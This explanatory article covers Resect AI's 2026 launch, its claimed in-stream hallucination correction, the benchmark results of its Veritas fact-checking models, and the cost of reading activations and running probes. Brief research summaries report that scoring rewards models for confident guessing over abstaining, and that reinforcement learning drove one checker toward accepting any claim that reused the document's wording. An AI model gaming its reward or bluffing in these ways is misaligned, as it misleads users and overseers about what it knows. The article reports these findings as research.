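# Resect AI: its $25 million launch and its tools for detecting, correcting and auditing language-model errors

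## What Resect AI is and what it announced

Resect AI is an American startup that builds software for catching and correcting false statements by large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It operated without publicity until September 3, 2026, when it launched publicly and announced $25 million in funding. The company says its software works inside a language model as the model writes, and can change the model's behavior before it produces a false statement. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, contrasted this with the usual monitoring tools, which examine text only after a model has produced it.

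Resect raised the $25 million from private equity investors it did not name, according to *Resect launches with $25M to reduce hallucinations in AI models* (2026), an article in the business technology trade publication SiliconANGLE. The article calls the round early funding, without a label such as seed or Series A. Resect plans to spend the money on research and development, bringing its products to market and hiring. It had 30 employees at launch and wanted 50 by the end of 2026, about four months later.

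Kevin Owens is the chief executive. He founded the company with Tommy Lofgren, who heads product and marketing, Tyler Gerber, who runs operations, and Tim Walton, who leads the work on AI. In the launch coverage, Owens speaks about trust and compliance, and Walton about the technology. GeekWire describes the company as led by scientists and engineers but gives no earlier employers or publications for any of the four.

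Outlets disagree about where the company is. GeekWire puts the headquarters in Washougal, a Washington city of roughly 18,000 people on the Columbia River, across from Portland and 175 miles south of Seattle. SiliconANGLE calls Resect a Seattle company, and Raising.fi's *Resect AI Secures $25 Million in Latest Funding Round* places it in Portland, Oregon. GeekWire is probably right, since its account is the most detailed and Owens told the site why the founders had picked Washougal. The confusion is understandable because only four people, including the founders, work at the office on Washougal's Main Street, while the rest of the staff live around Seattle and in California, New York and Texas. Resect also plans an engineering and business office in the Seattle area, and says it has recruited PhDs from both Seattle and Portland.

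Much of the coverage draws on the company's news release, and outlets repeat the same quotations from Owens and Walton. GeekWire also spoke with Owens. None of the outlets describes a demonstration of the product or quotes a customer or an outside researcher. There is little reason to doubt the routine facts about people and money, but so far the only source for the technical claims is Resect itself.

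Resect aims to sell to customers in publishing, finance, healthcare, research and education, where a wrong fact can be expensive. Owens argues that AI has "prematurely been put in a position of trust", and that a label telling people to use a product at their own risk is no substitute for governance. A bank or hospital that answers to a regulator would presumably agree. Such a buyer wants fewer errors and a record of what the system did when one got through.

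### How a language model writes

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Software splits the user's question into tokens and converts each into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes in information from earlier tokens, does some arithmetic and passes an updated list to the next layer. The numbers the model computes along the way are called its activations. A mid-sized model might have 36 layers that each output 4,096 numbers per token, about 147,000 per token in total, not counting intermediate results inside the layers.

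The model uses the last layer's list to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, which can have more than 100,000 entries. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities. If token *i* has the score *z*ᵢ, its probability is exp(*z*ᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(*z*ⱼ) over all tokens *j* in the vocabulary. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process for the next. It often picks at random in proportion to the probabilities instead of always taking the most likely token. This makes the writing less stiff, but it occasionally lets through an unlikely token, which may be wrong.

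Suppose someone asks about the death of a little-known composer, and the model has written "She died in". Nearly every plausible next token belongs to a year or a place. If the training text gave the date many times, the model gives most of the probability to the correct year. If the date was rare or missing, the model spreads the probability out, with perhaps 12% on 1891, 10% on 1888 and smaller shares on many other years. The software still draws a year, and "1891" looks the same in both cases. The model then continues from that year, so the next sentence may describe a memorial concert in 1892.

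That invented date is a hallucination, which here means a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models", as quoted in the American Intellectual Property Law Association's *Is AI Hallucination a Proper Term in Patents*. SiliconANGLE's definition adds that the model presents the falsehood with high confidence. In practice the word also covers statements that lack support. If a model summarizes a hospital patient's record and mentions a penicillin allergy that isn't in the record, that is a hallucination even if the patient has the allergy.

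The two halves of that definition require different checks. Checking whether a statement has support requires comparing it with the document, while checking whether it is true requires knowledge of the world or some internal sign that the model was guessing. Resect's launch statements refer to hallucinations in general and do not distinguish unsupported statements from false ones.

### Why models guess

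According to SiliconANGLE, language models predict patterns learned in training and do not look facts up in a memory, so they guess where the data has gaps. It adds that later training pushes many of them to seem helpful, and a confident answer seems more helpful than "I don't know".

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues gave a fuller version in September 2025, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Part of their argument concerns the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text. A model can get some facts right without having seen every case, because they follow patterns, as spelling does. Birthdays don't, so a model can't work out a birthday that never appeared in the text. An old statistical rule of thumb, from Alan Turing and I. J. Good, holds that the share of observations seen exactly once in a sample is a fair estimate of how much remains unseen. Kalai and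 colleagues use a version of it to set a lower limit on error. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model fresh from this stage should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

A model could still decline to answer, which researchers call abstention. The other part of the argument is that models seldom abstain because most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model with probability *p* of being right then expects *p* points from guessing and zero from abstaining, so it should guess even when *p* is tiny. Students have the same incentive in an exam with no penalty for wrong answers. Developers who train and select models for high scores on such tests end up with models that guess.

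If a wrong answer loses *c* points, a guess with probability *p* of being right scores *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) on average, which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). With a one-point penalty, a model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. With a three-point penalty, it should be more than 75% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues want test makers to state such a penalty in the instructions, so that models have a reason not to answer when they are unsure.

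If they are right, much of the problem comes from how models are trained, and a model's internal state may differ between answers it has learned and answers it is guessing. A tool like Resect's would depend on that difference. It would have more trouble with errors the model learned because the wrong answer was common in its training text, since the model's internal state would show no uncertainty.

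The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this habit of guessing with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions. It reported a "hallucination rate" of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026). Its earlier *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reported rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

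These percentages are easy to misread because they leave out every question the model got right. They measure how often, on the remaining questions, the model gave a wrong answer when it could have abstained. If a model answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly, a rate of 59% means it gives wrong answers to about 24 of the other 40 and abstains on 16, so about a quarter of all its responses are false. At a rate of 4%, it would give one or two wrong answers and abstain on the rest. A model can therefore lower its rate by abstaining more, without getting more questions right. The test also uses short factual questions, so it provides little evidence of how often a model includes invented details in a long report.

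The gap between 4% and 59% both strengthens and weakens the case for Resect's tools. Some of the strongest models still guess a great deal, but a customer who mainly wants less guessing can get part of the way there by switching models. Resect's tools would have to add enough beyond that to be worth buying.

### The five functions

Resect says its technology lets users observe, detect, interpret, audit and modify a language model's behavior, according to Pulse 2.0's *Resect AI Launches Out Of Stealth With $25 Million In Funding*. The company has not publicly defined any of these five verbs, so readers have to infer what they mean from ordinary usage and from what engineers commonly do with language models.

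Observing would mean reading the model's activations while it runs. This is easy for engineers who run a model on their own machine, since they can record its activations with a few lines of code. Detecting is much harder because the software has to find, among more than 100,000 numbers per token, a pattern that occurs with false statements but not with true ones. Interpreting goes further and means finding the reason for the error, which a detector may not provide even if its warnings are reliable.

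Software could modify the outcome by altering the model's activations so that a different token becomes likely, or by cruder means such as stopping the model and making it start the sentence again. Resect did not say in its launch statements which of these it does. Auditing requires an audit trail, a stored record from which a third party can reconstruct what the system did. GeekWire reports that the platform would produce this record as it intervenes, for use in compliance and due diligence.

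The functions depend on each other, so their weaknesses compound. If a detector catches 80% of hallucinations and the correction step fixes half of those, the system removes 40%. An audit trail that logs warnings also omits any error the detector missed.

Resect describes all this as "in-stream", meaning that it happens inside the model while the model generates the answer. The alternative is a post-hoc check, which evaluates finished text, typically with a second model and sometimes against a source document. A post-hoc check works on text from any model, including one whose maker keeps the activations private, and it can evaluate a whole sentence at once. But the false statement already exists when the check begins, the model may have built several more sentences on it, and someone has to decide whether to delete the passage or regenerate it.

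GeekWire reports that Resect's in-stream system steps in before a hallucination can occur, but Resect has not said at what point its software intervenes. In the composer example, the software might read the activations after the model has processed the question but before it has written a word, and conclude that the model lacks the date. Or it might wait until "She died in", when it would have more to go on because the model is about to produce a specific year. It could also let the model write "1891" and catch the error before the text reaches the reader's screen. That would fit the word "before" only loosely, though a customer might not mind.

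In the boldest statement in the launch material, Walton says that the technology "observes exactly when and how models fail, and surgically fixes them". The company's name implies the same precision, since to resect is to cut out diseased tissue while leaving healthy tissue alone. One could test this claim by measuring the share of false statements that the software removes and the share of correct statements that it spoils. Resect has published neither figure for its in-stream technology. GeekWire writes that the platform stops fabrications at the source, while SiliconANGLE makes the much more believable claim that it captures and reduces them.

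GeekWire also reports that Resect calls the technology patented. If Resect holds a granted patent on its in-stream method, a description of the method is already public, perhaps under the name of an individual inventor or an earlier owner. US law requires that description to be detailed enough for a skilled person to make and use the invention. But GeekWire gives no patent number, and neither SiliconANGLE nor Pulse 2.0 mentions a patent. Companies sometimes say "patented" when they have only filed an application, which patent offices normally keep confidential for the first 18 months.

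Even people who have read the document could disagree about what it covers. AIPLA complains that "hallucination" now has two contradictory meanings, one popular with the public and the other known mainly to a small group of scientists and engineers, and that the word may lead people to misread a patent or be unsure what it means. A patent claim to detect "hallucinations" would need its own definition of the term.

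### From a factual model to NeuroWave

SiliconANGLE reports, citing the company, that Resect's founders set out to build an unusually factual language model of their own before making tools for other people's models. Having their own model let them control the data. They also developed a training process for it that included reinforcement learning, in which software scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

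They say they then found that the training process also worked on the Chinese company DeepSeek's models, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, all existing families of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter. That left less reason to build a model from scratch, so the company turned to tools that work within a model's architecture to intercept misbehavior and redirect it before a hallucination happens. The change also makes commercial sense, because $25 million is substantial funding for a software company with 50 employees but would cover very little of the expense of competing to train leading models.

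Resect's history involves two technologies, which some coverage conflates. Extra training changes a model's parameters once, before anyone uses it, so the customer receives a different model. In-stream tools leave the parameters alone and act on each answer as the model writes it. Raising.fi describes only the training, saying that Resect improves factual grounding through proprietary reinforcement learning and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a narrower task). GeekWire describes the in-stream tools. Resect may well intend to sell both, but success with one would be weak evidence that the other works. The claim about DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama is about the training process, and Resect has not said which models its in-stream tools can work on.

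The planned commercial product is the NeuroWave Product Suite, an audit tool for large organizations that would rest on the in-stream tools. SiliconANGLE reports that the company describes it as a polygraph for neural networks. A polygraph records pulse, breathing and sweating, which tend to change when a person lies but can also change when they don't, and an examiner infers from them whether the subject is lying. The comparison is apt because software that reads activations also relies on indirect signs and has much the same limitation. A model that guesses a date is also not obviously lying, so even a good lie detector for models, if someone built one, might miss many ordinary hallucinations.

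Alongside NeuroWave, Resect promises open-source software, whose code anyone may read, run and change. Pulse 2.0 accurately calls the software forthcoming, while GeekWire implies that it is already out by saying that the company launched to commercialize an open-source technology. Resect linked to a repository on GitHub, a code-sharing site, but SiliconANGLE found it empty on September 4. Resect probably plans to give away the basic tools and charge for a version with support and reporting features, as is common in business software. A patent would not necessarily prevent this, since some open-source licenses include permission to use the patents involved. Any competent laboratory could check Resect's central claim within weeks if the repository included working detection code, but a viewer for somebody else's detection results would be of little help.

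By the time of the launch, the company had a public page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, under the name Resect Research Labs. The page lists 12 team members, gives the group's interests as fact checking and detecting and mitigating hallucinations, and offers two small fact-checking models called Veritas.

### What Resect has not disclosed

The launch coverage includes no valuation for the company, so the size of the investors' stake is unknown. It also lists no prices, no paying or trial customers, and no release dates for NeuroWave or the open-source tools.

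Resect's main technical omission is its method. The company has not said which activations its software reads, how it recognizes a hallucination in them, or what it changes when it finds one. It also has not said how much the extra work slows a model down, which would matter to anyone running a service for thousands of users. Walton says the company has spent extensive time and money studying how models think and what makes them choose their answers, but a technical report on that research would support the company's case better than his statement does. Secrecy is normal for a young company with rivals and does not mean the technology fails, but a bank or hospital thinking of buying it would have to run its own tests.

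As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that Resect AI had released a product, named a customer or made a prominent hire since the first week of September. The deadline for reaching 50 employees was less than a month away.

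## The fact-checking models Resect has published

The only technology Resect has published is Veritas, a pair of small language models, with 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters, that judge whether a document supports a statement. Resect made them by fine-tuning two models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. Featherless, a company that hosts open-weight models, lists release dates of May 13, 2026 for the larger model (*Veritas-8B-Fact-Checker-Non-Thinking-1.0*, 2026) and May 14 for the smaller (*Veritas-0.6B-Fact-Checker-Non-Thinking-1.0*, 2026), almost four months before Resect's launch. Both carry the Apache 2.0 license, which lets anyone use, alter and sell them.

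Resect Research Labs describes the two models as work on factual grounding "via RL [reinforcement learning] and other fine-tuning methods". The larger model's card, *Veritas-8B-Fact-Checker-Non-Thinking-1.0*, gives scores and sample code but no training data or recipe. Few people seem to have tried the models. A Hugging Face listing showed 570 downloads for the 8B model and 194 for the 0.6B.

### How Veritas checks a claim

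The user supplies a document and a claim. Software puts both into a fixed template, which Veritas processes to produce a single token. The sample code switches off Qwen3's "thinking" mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering.

The code runs on MiniCheck, an open-source fact-checking library, in a mode named after the AI company Bespoke Labs. According to the documentation from Ollama, a tool for running models on one's own computer, Bespoke's own checker takes a document and a claim and outputs Yes or No. Veritas presumably does the same. The library uses the probability that Veritas assigns to the "supported" answer as the score. It labels scores above 0.5 as 1 (supported) and lower scores as 0 (unsupported).

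In the model card's example, the document describes students who meet in a school library to study for their final exams. The claim that they are preparing for an examination scores 0.947, while the claim that they are on vacation scores 0.009. Resect took this easy example from the documentation for Bespoke's checker. The card has no data on how well the scores match real accuracy, so 0.947 doesn't necessarily mean a 94.7% chance that the document supports the claim.

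*MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024), the paper behind the library, gives an example of a harder case. In an interview, a guest accepts that airlines can't control the weather but insists that they can control their labor problems. A language model summarized this by writing that some airlines call both factors uncontrollable "but experts disagree". One of the four facts in that sentence is wrong, because the guest agreed about the weather. To detect the error, a checker has to use two remarks from the transcript.

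Checkers of this type work best on one sentence at a time, so a long answer needs many checks. Tang and colleagues cite biographies of 110 to 150 words that each contain 26 to 41 separate facts. Comparing every fact with five documents takes 130 to 205 checks per biography. This number of checks is the main argument for small models that produce one token. In 2024, running GPT-4 on their 13,000 test claims cost $107, while running their own best model cost 24 cents.

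### Balanced accuracy and the benchmark

Resect reports its results as balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims and the share of unsupported claims that a checker judges correctly:

balanced accuracy = ½ × [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)]

TP is the number of supported claims the checker accepts, and FN is the number it wrongly rejects. TN is the number of unsupported claims it rejects, and FP is the number it wrongly accepts. Suppose a test has 100 supported claims and 20 unsupported ones. A checker that always answers "supported" is useless, but it gets 100 of 120 right, which is 83% accuracy. Its balanced accuracy is the average of 100% on supported claims and 0% on unsupported ones, or 50%, the same as flipping a coin.

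The test is LLM-AggreFact, which Tang and colleagues assembled from existing datasets in which people had judged whether a document supports a claim. It began with 10 datasets and now has 11, containing 29,320 test claims. Most of the claims are sentences written by language models. Claims with only partial support generally count as unsupported.

Four of the datasets test summaries. AggreFact-CNN has summaries of news articles that run to several sentences, and AggreFact-XSum has single-sentence ones. TofuEval-MediaSum uses broadcast interviews, and TofuEval-MeetingBank uses city council meetings. Another four test answers to questions: ClaimVerify has sentences from AI search engines, paired with the web pages they cite; LFQA has answers to questions from the "Explain Like I'm Five" forum; ExpertQA has answers to questions written by specialists in 32 fields; and FactCheck-GPT has answers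 broken into single facts. REVEAL checks steps of a model's reasoning against Wikipedia. WiCE checks sentences from Wikipedia against their cited sources, and is the only set in which people wrote the claims. RAGTruth, which was added late, covers text that models wrote from documents supplied to them. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) notes that RAGTruth's annotators marked hallucinations down to the word.

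A system's overall score is the unweighted average of its balanced accuracies on the 11 datasets. RAGTruth therefore counts the same as WiCE, with its 358 claims, even though RAGTruth supplies more than half of all the claims.

### What the training gained

The 0.6B model averages 72.30, up from 64.93 for the Qwen3 model it started from. The 8B model went from 73.17 to 75.47. Resect describes the second gain as "2.3%" on its model card, but it is 2.3 percentage points, or about 3% of the starting score. The training removed about a fifth of the small model's errors and a twelfth of the large one's.

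The small model has the better result of the two. After training, it comes within a point of the untrained 8B model, which is 13 times its size and costs far more to run. The gain shrinks quickly as models get larger, but small models usually have more room to improve, so this doesn't mean the method would fail on larger ones.

The table gives the 8B model's results by dataset. The scores come from Resect's model card. The counts come from *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026), a paper about a rival checker that Hobbs and Hinson sell.

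| Dataset | Test claims | Unsupported | Qwen3-8B | Veritas 8B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClaimVerify | 1,088 | 27% | 67.71 | 72.40 | +4.69 |
| RAGTruth | 16,371 | 8% | 76.91 | 81.30 | +4.39 |
| LFQA | 1,911 | 41% | 80.62 | 84.14 | +3.52 |
| AggreFact-XSum | 558 | 49% | 71.25 | 74.33 | +3.08 |
| WiCE | 358 | 69% | 76.16 | 79.06 | +2.90 |
| TofuEval-MediaSum | 726 | 24% | 69.05 | 71.83 | +2.78 |
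| AggreFact-CNN | 558 | 10% | 66.30 | 68.84 | +2.54 |
| REVEAL | 1,710 | 77% | 84.81 | 86.94 | +2.13 |
| ExpertQA | 3,702 | 20% | 57.14 | 58.12 | +0.98 |
| FactCheck-GPT | 1,566 | 76% | 77.39 | 76.75 | −0.64 |
| TofuEval-MeetingBank | 772 | 19% | 77.50 | 76.44 | −1.06 |

The two largest gains, on ClaimVerify and RAGTruth, are useful because both benchmarks involve a model answering from documents it has found or received, which is how a bank or hospital would probably use a chatbot on its own files. The ExpertQA score of 58 is less encouraging, since it is not far above chance and specialists' questions are also close to what Resect's customers would ask. But every system does badly on ExpertQA, and the leaders only reach about 60.

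Some of the changes are too small to mean much. MeetingBank has only 150 unsupported claims, so missing three more of them would lower the score by a point. AggreFact-CNN has only 57, so its 2.54-point gain could come from three claims. But the 4.39-point gain on RAGTruth is very unlikely to be luck, because if it came from unsupported claims alone, it would require catching more than 100 additional ones.

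Resect gives no margin of error for the average. Hobbs and Hinson give one for their own system. When they compared it with another checker on the same 29,320 claims, the 95% interval for the difference was about 0.9 points either way. If the uncertainty is similar for the difference between Veritas and Qwen3-8B, chance is very unlikely to explain a 2.3-point gain.

Neither of the card's two rows shows how Qwen3-8B performs with its thinking mode on. Users who can wait a few seconds per claim therefore can't tell from the card whether the free base model already beats Veritas in that mode.

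The card also omits the two rates that are averaged to get balanced accuracy, which are the share of unsupported claims caught and the share of supported claims accepted. A customer would care about these more than the average. In 1,000 claims like those in RAGTruth, about 78 would be unsupported. If Veritas is right 81.3% of the time on both kinds, it catches 63 of the 78 but also flags 172 supported claims, so roughly three warnings in four are false alarms. If it instead catches 70% of unsupported claims and accepts 92.6% of supported ones, its balanced accuracy is still 81.3%, but it catches 55 and raises 68 false alarms. An editor who has to look at every warning would much prefer the second checker, while a hospital might prefer the first because it misses fewer unsupported claims.

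### Other checkers on the same test

Veritas scores some way below the leading systems. When Hobbs and Hinson checked the public leaderboard on November 9 and 15, 2026, the top score was 79.5, held by nimble-v4-max, a 27-billion-parameter model from Bespoke Labs. Their own GauntletScore, which puts questions to three commercial models and combines the answers, also scored 79.5. Most of the top systems are "decision models", which return probabilities for set answers instead of writing text. Companies began releasing them in 2026.

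Size explains only part of the gap. Bespoke's 9B model scores 77.8 and its much older 7B checker scores 77.4, as Bespoke Labs' *bespoke minicheck* reports. Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026) got 78.1 from a one-billion-parameter model in *ThinknCheck*.

| System | Parameters | Average | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| nimble-v4-max | 27B | 79.5 | Hobbs and Hinson |
| GauntletScore | three models | 79.5 | Hobbs and Hinson |
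| Clef (Cloudflare) | 27B | 79.0 | Hobbs and Hinson |
| ThinknCheck | 1B | 78.1 | Rao and colleagues |
| nimble-v4 | 9B | 77.8 | Hobbs and Hinson |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 7B | 77.4 | Bespoke Labs |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | undisclosed | 77.2 | Rao and colleagues |
| GPT-4o (2024) | undisclosed | 75.9 | Rao and colleagues |
| **Veritas 8B** | 8B | 75.5 | Resect Research Labs |
| Qwen3-8B | 8B | 73.2 | Resect Research Labs |
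| **Veritas 0.6B** | 0.6B | 72.3 | Featherless |

The comparison least favorable to Resect is with the original MiniCheck model, which has 770 million parameters and was released with the benchmark in April 2024. MiniCheck averaged 74.7 on the ten datasets the benchmark had then. Veritas 8B, Resect's larger model, averages 74.9 on the same ten, although it has about ten times as many parameters and came out two years later.

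Veritas does better on AggreFact-CNN, where it scores 68.8 and the six systems with the best overall averages score between 63.9 and 67.8, though its lead amounts to a claim or two. Companies can also build Veritas into products for free, while Bespoke Labs released its 7B checker for non-commercial use only. ThinknCheck had an advantage because Rao and colleagues trained it on LLM-AggreFact's development examples, which come from the same sources as the test. Resect says it did not train Veritas on any LLM-AggreFact data.

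Rao and colleagues' experiments also make Resect's small model look more interesting. Their checker writes a short rationale before its verdict, and when they trained the same model to give only the verdict, it scored 57.5. Reinforcement learning on the untrained model, with rewards for a correct format and a correct answer, lowered its score from 55.7 to 52.6, and the model drifted toward accepting any claim that reused the document's wording. Resect reports a gain of more than seven points on a smaller model that gives no rationale. Without the training recipe, outsiders can't tell whether Resect found a better way to apply reinforcement learning or whether most of the gain came from ordinary fine-tuning of a base model that was already better at the task.

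### Errors in the benchmark's labels

Every score above measures agreement with human labels, and some of the labels are wrong. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking datasets, including all 11 in LLM-AggreFact. Four strong language models judged each example, and three further model-based judges assessed the reasoning behind any verdict that contradicted the human label. Two people then reviewed each of the 344 examples in which a model had contradicted the label and given a reasonable argument.

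The reviewers concluded that 117 examples (6.7% of the whole collection) had the wrong label and 159 (9.1%) were ambiguous. The models were wrong in only 68. In one ambiguous case, a claim about the "Red Devils" is checked against an article that refers to "United". A football fan knows that both names mean Manchester United, but a careful annotator who doesn't follow football would call the claim unsupported.

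Bespoke's 7B MiniCheck model fell from second to fifth of nine systems after Seo and colleagues corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous examples, and OpenAI's o1 was among the systems that overtook it. The method probably exaggerates this shift a little. Reviewers only checked labels that large language models had disputed, so the corrections could only favor the kind of answer such models give. Seo and colleagues left the four models that disputed the labels out of the ranking, but o1 is closely related to two of them.

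They also warn against applying the combined 16% to the full datasets. They had discarded over 40% of the original examples, many of them too vague to verify, and balanced the rest between supported and unsupported claims, so the true rate in LLM-AggreFact could be higher or lower.

Still, a gain of 2.3 points looks small when 6.7% of the labels are wrong and 9.1% are ambiguous. Whether that undermines Resect's result depends on the kind of error. Random mistakes push all scores toward 50, which shrinks real differences between models. With 7% of labels flipped at random in a balanced test, a true gain of 2.7 points would show up as 2.3. Systematic errors are more worrying. If annotators tend to reject any claim that needs a little outside knowledge, a model can raise its score by becoming equally strict, without getting better at spotting hallucinations.

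After their review, Seo and colleagues kept 43 of 50 unsupported examples from RAGTruth, one of the better results among the 11 datasets. They kept 35 of 50 from ClaimVerify and 21 of 47 from AggreFact-CNN. The labels behind Veritas's gain on RAGTruth are therefore fairly sound, but those behind its gain on ClaimVerify are weaker, and most of the labels on unsupported examples in AggreFact-CNN, where it also scores well, are doubtful. ExpertQA had the most ambiguous examples of the 11, which may be part of the reason no system scores far above 60 there.

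Resect's training probably made Qwen3-8B a modestly better checker, though the exact improvement is hard to determine. The 0.4-point gap between Veritas 8B and GPT-4o is not meaningful, but the four-point gap to the top of the leaderboard is more likely to be real.

These scores also may not carry over to a customer's own documents. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) tested five leading checkers on 11 datasets and found that they often disagreed with each other and were biased against claims that paraphrase heavily or draw on distant parts of a document. Arithmetic is another weakness. Rao and colleagues turned school math problems into 2,634 claims, half of them false, and the 7B MiniCheck model got 51.3% right. Resect has published no such test for Veritas, so anyone using it to check a financial report should run one first.

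### Veritas and the in-stream product

Veritas checks finished text against a supplied document. Its scores are evidence that Resect's team can train and evaluate a competent fact-checker, but they don't test intervention inside a model, which is what the company raised money to sell.

The difference matters most when there is no document. If a model invents 1891 as the year of a composer's death, Veritas can flag it only if someone has provided a biography with the right date. If the biography also gives 1891, Veritas is likely to approve the error. The benchmark has the same limit, and LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* explains that it does not focus on whether models answer correctly from memory about obscure subjects.

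A developer could get closer to real-time checking by running Veritas after each sentence and holding the sentence back until the result is ready. Bespoke Labs reports about 200 milliseconds per response for its 7B model, so the delay might be tolerable. Users would see fewer false statements, but one model would still be checking another's output, as in many existing products.

Veritas also supports only part of Resect's claim that its factuality training works on DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama. Both Veritas models are Qwen models. They judge claims instead of writing answers, so their scores can't show that a model trained this way hallucinates less. To show that, Resect would have to measure how often a model that writes answers hallucinates before and after the training.

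Veritas could supply training data for the in-stream tools. A probe that detects false statements from activations needs many labeled examples, and Veritas could label millions of sentences at low cost. Resect has not said that it does this. If it does, and the sentences are about as hard to check as those in LLM-AggreFact, roughly a quarter of the labels would be wrong.

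## Getting access to a model's activations

Resect's in-stream product must read a model's activations before it can do anything else, and whether that is possible depends on who runs the model. On a machine the customer controls, engineers attach a hook, a short piece of code that the inference software (the program that runs the model) calls whenever a chosen layer finishes. The hook copies the layer's activations for the current token and lets the calculation continue. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) includes a few dozen lines of example code that read activations from layer 16 of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers.

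The hook runs at a middle layer, when the model still has half its layers to go before it picks a token. Software that detects a problem there could in principle change that same token. The detector would have to finish in three or four milliseconds, because a model of this size can produce a token every 7 milliseconds.

### What a hook costs

The example runs on vLLM, a popular open-source inference program, and has to switch off one of vLLM's main speed-ups. This speed-up normally lets the GPU, the chip that does the model's arithmetic, replay a recorded sequence of operations without waiting for the computer's main processor. An ordinary hook runs on the main processor, so the GPU has to wait for it.

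Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, measured the overhead on three models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. With seven hooks in every layer, the standard method added 34% to 60%, while their own tool, DMI-Lib, added 0.4% to 6.8%. DMI-Lib makes copying the activations part of the GPU's recorded sequence, stores the copies in a reserved area of GPU memory, and moves them to the computer's ordinary memory in the background. When they removed the reserved area in a test on a smaller model, the overhead during writing rose from 5% to 64%, nearly all of it from disrupting the model's computation rather than from moving the data.

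In a simulated live service, DMI-Lib raised the time per token on Llama-3.1-8B from 7.0 to 7.3 milliseconds, a difference no reader would notice. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) describes an open-source plug-in from IBM that can read and modify activations in vLLM. When Yu and colleagues tested an earlier version of the plug-in, each token took five to eight times as long as normal, even with one request per second.

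With background copying, the activations may reach the main processor after the model has chosen its token. That is fine for keeping a record, but a drawback for Resect because it is too late to stop a false date. A detector that must act on the current token would have to run on the GPU as part of the model's computation, which could add significant overhead even if background copying adds little.

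vLLM has had its own extraction feature since version 0.18.0. According to ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States*, a comparison by the group behind DMI-Lib, the documented version saves activations for the user's prompt and not for the tokens the model writes. A developer could use it to test whether a model seems to know when the little-known composer died before it starts to answer. It can't follow the model to "She died in", where the guess happens.

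Reading activations can also change a model's output. Yu and colleagues found that copying the lists of numbers passed between layers left the output exactly the same. But certain hooks inside the attention step, where each token takes in information from earlier ones, changed the output slightly in the 16-bit format that models commonly use. The attention weights, which set how much each token draws on each earlier one, weren't available at all because modern attention code never stores them. A company that wants them has to use slower code or rewrite the fast version.

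### How much data

One example is Qwen3-8B, the base model for Resect's larger fact-checker. Qwen lists 36 layers for the model, and Schmitt-Ulms's *Extracting hidden states from vLLM* reports that each layer outputs 4,096 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, that is 8,192 bytes per token for one layer and about 295 kilobytes for all 36.

| Layers read | Per token | 500-token answer | 8,192-token document |
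|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 KB | 4 MB | 67 MB |
| 4 | 33 KB | 16 MB | 268 MB |
| 36 | 295 KB | 147 MB | 2.4 GB |

A full set of layer outputs for a 500-token answer is tens of thousands of times larger than the answer's text, which takes up around two kilobytes. Schmitt-Ulms concludes that even the 268 megabytes from four layers are too much to send back in a normal response. vLLM writes them to a file instead.

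An in-stream detector doesn't need to move most of this data, because a probe running on the GPU reduces each token's 4,096 numbers to one score and can then discard them. Even copying everything is manageable for a single conversation. At 7 milliseconds per token, 36 layers produce about 42 megabytes per second, while the link between a modern GPU and the main processor carries tens of gigabytes per second.

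Recording everything can still overload a busy server, especially with long prompts, because a model processes thousands of prompt tokens at once. Yu and colleagues deliberately caused an overload by reading 325 points in a model, including the attention weights, while it only processed prompts. The overhead reached 575% to 726%. They cut it from 692% to 56% by leaving some requests unrecorded, but a bank that has promised its regulator a complete record couldn't do that and would have to record fewer layers instead.

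### The cost of running a probe

Once the activations are available, a simple probe costs almost nothing. A linear probe multiplies each number in the list by a weight learned in training and adds up the results:

score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*₄₀₉₆*h*₄₀₉₆ + *b*

Here *h* stands for the activations, *w* for the weights and *b* for a constant. The probe performs about 8,200 arithmetic operations per token. A language model performs roughly two per parameter, and Qwen3-8B has 6.95 billion parameters outside its vocabulary tables, so it performs about 14 billion, around 1.7 million times as many as the probe. Putting a separate probe on each of the 36 layers would increase the model's arithmetic by only about one part in 47,000.

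Google has shown that this works in a real product. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that read one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. Having a second language model of similar size read every request could double the cost of the service. The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model classifier, because Gemini has already computed the activations. The team also tried having the probe decide clear cases and pass doubtful ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination made slightly fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error overlap. The work informed probes that Google has since deployed in public versions of Gemini.

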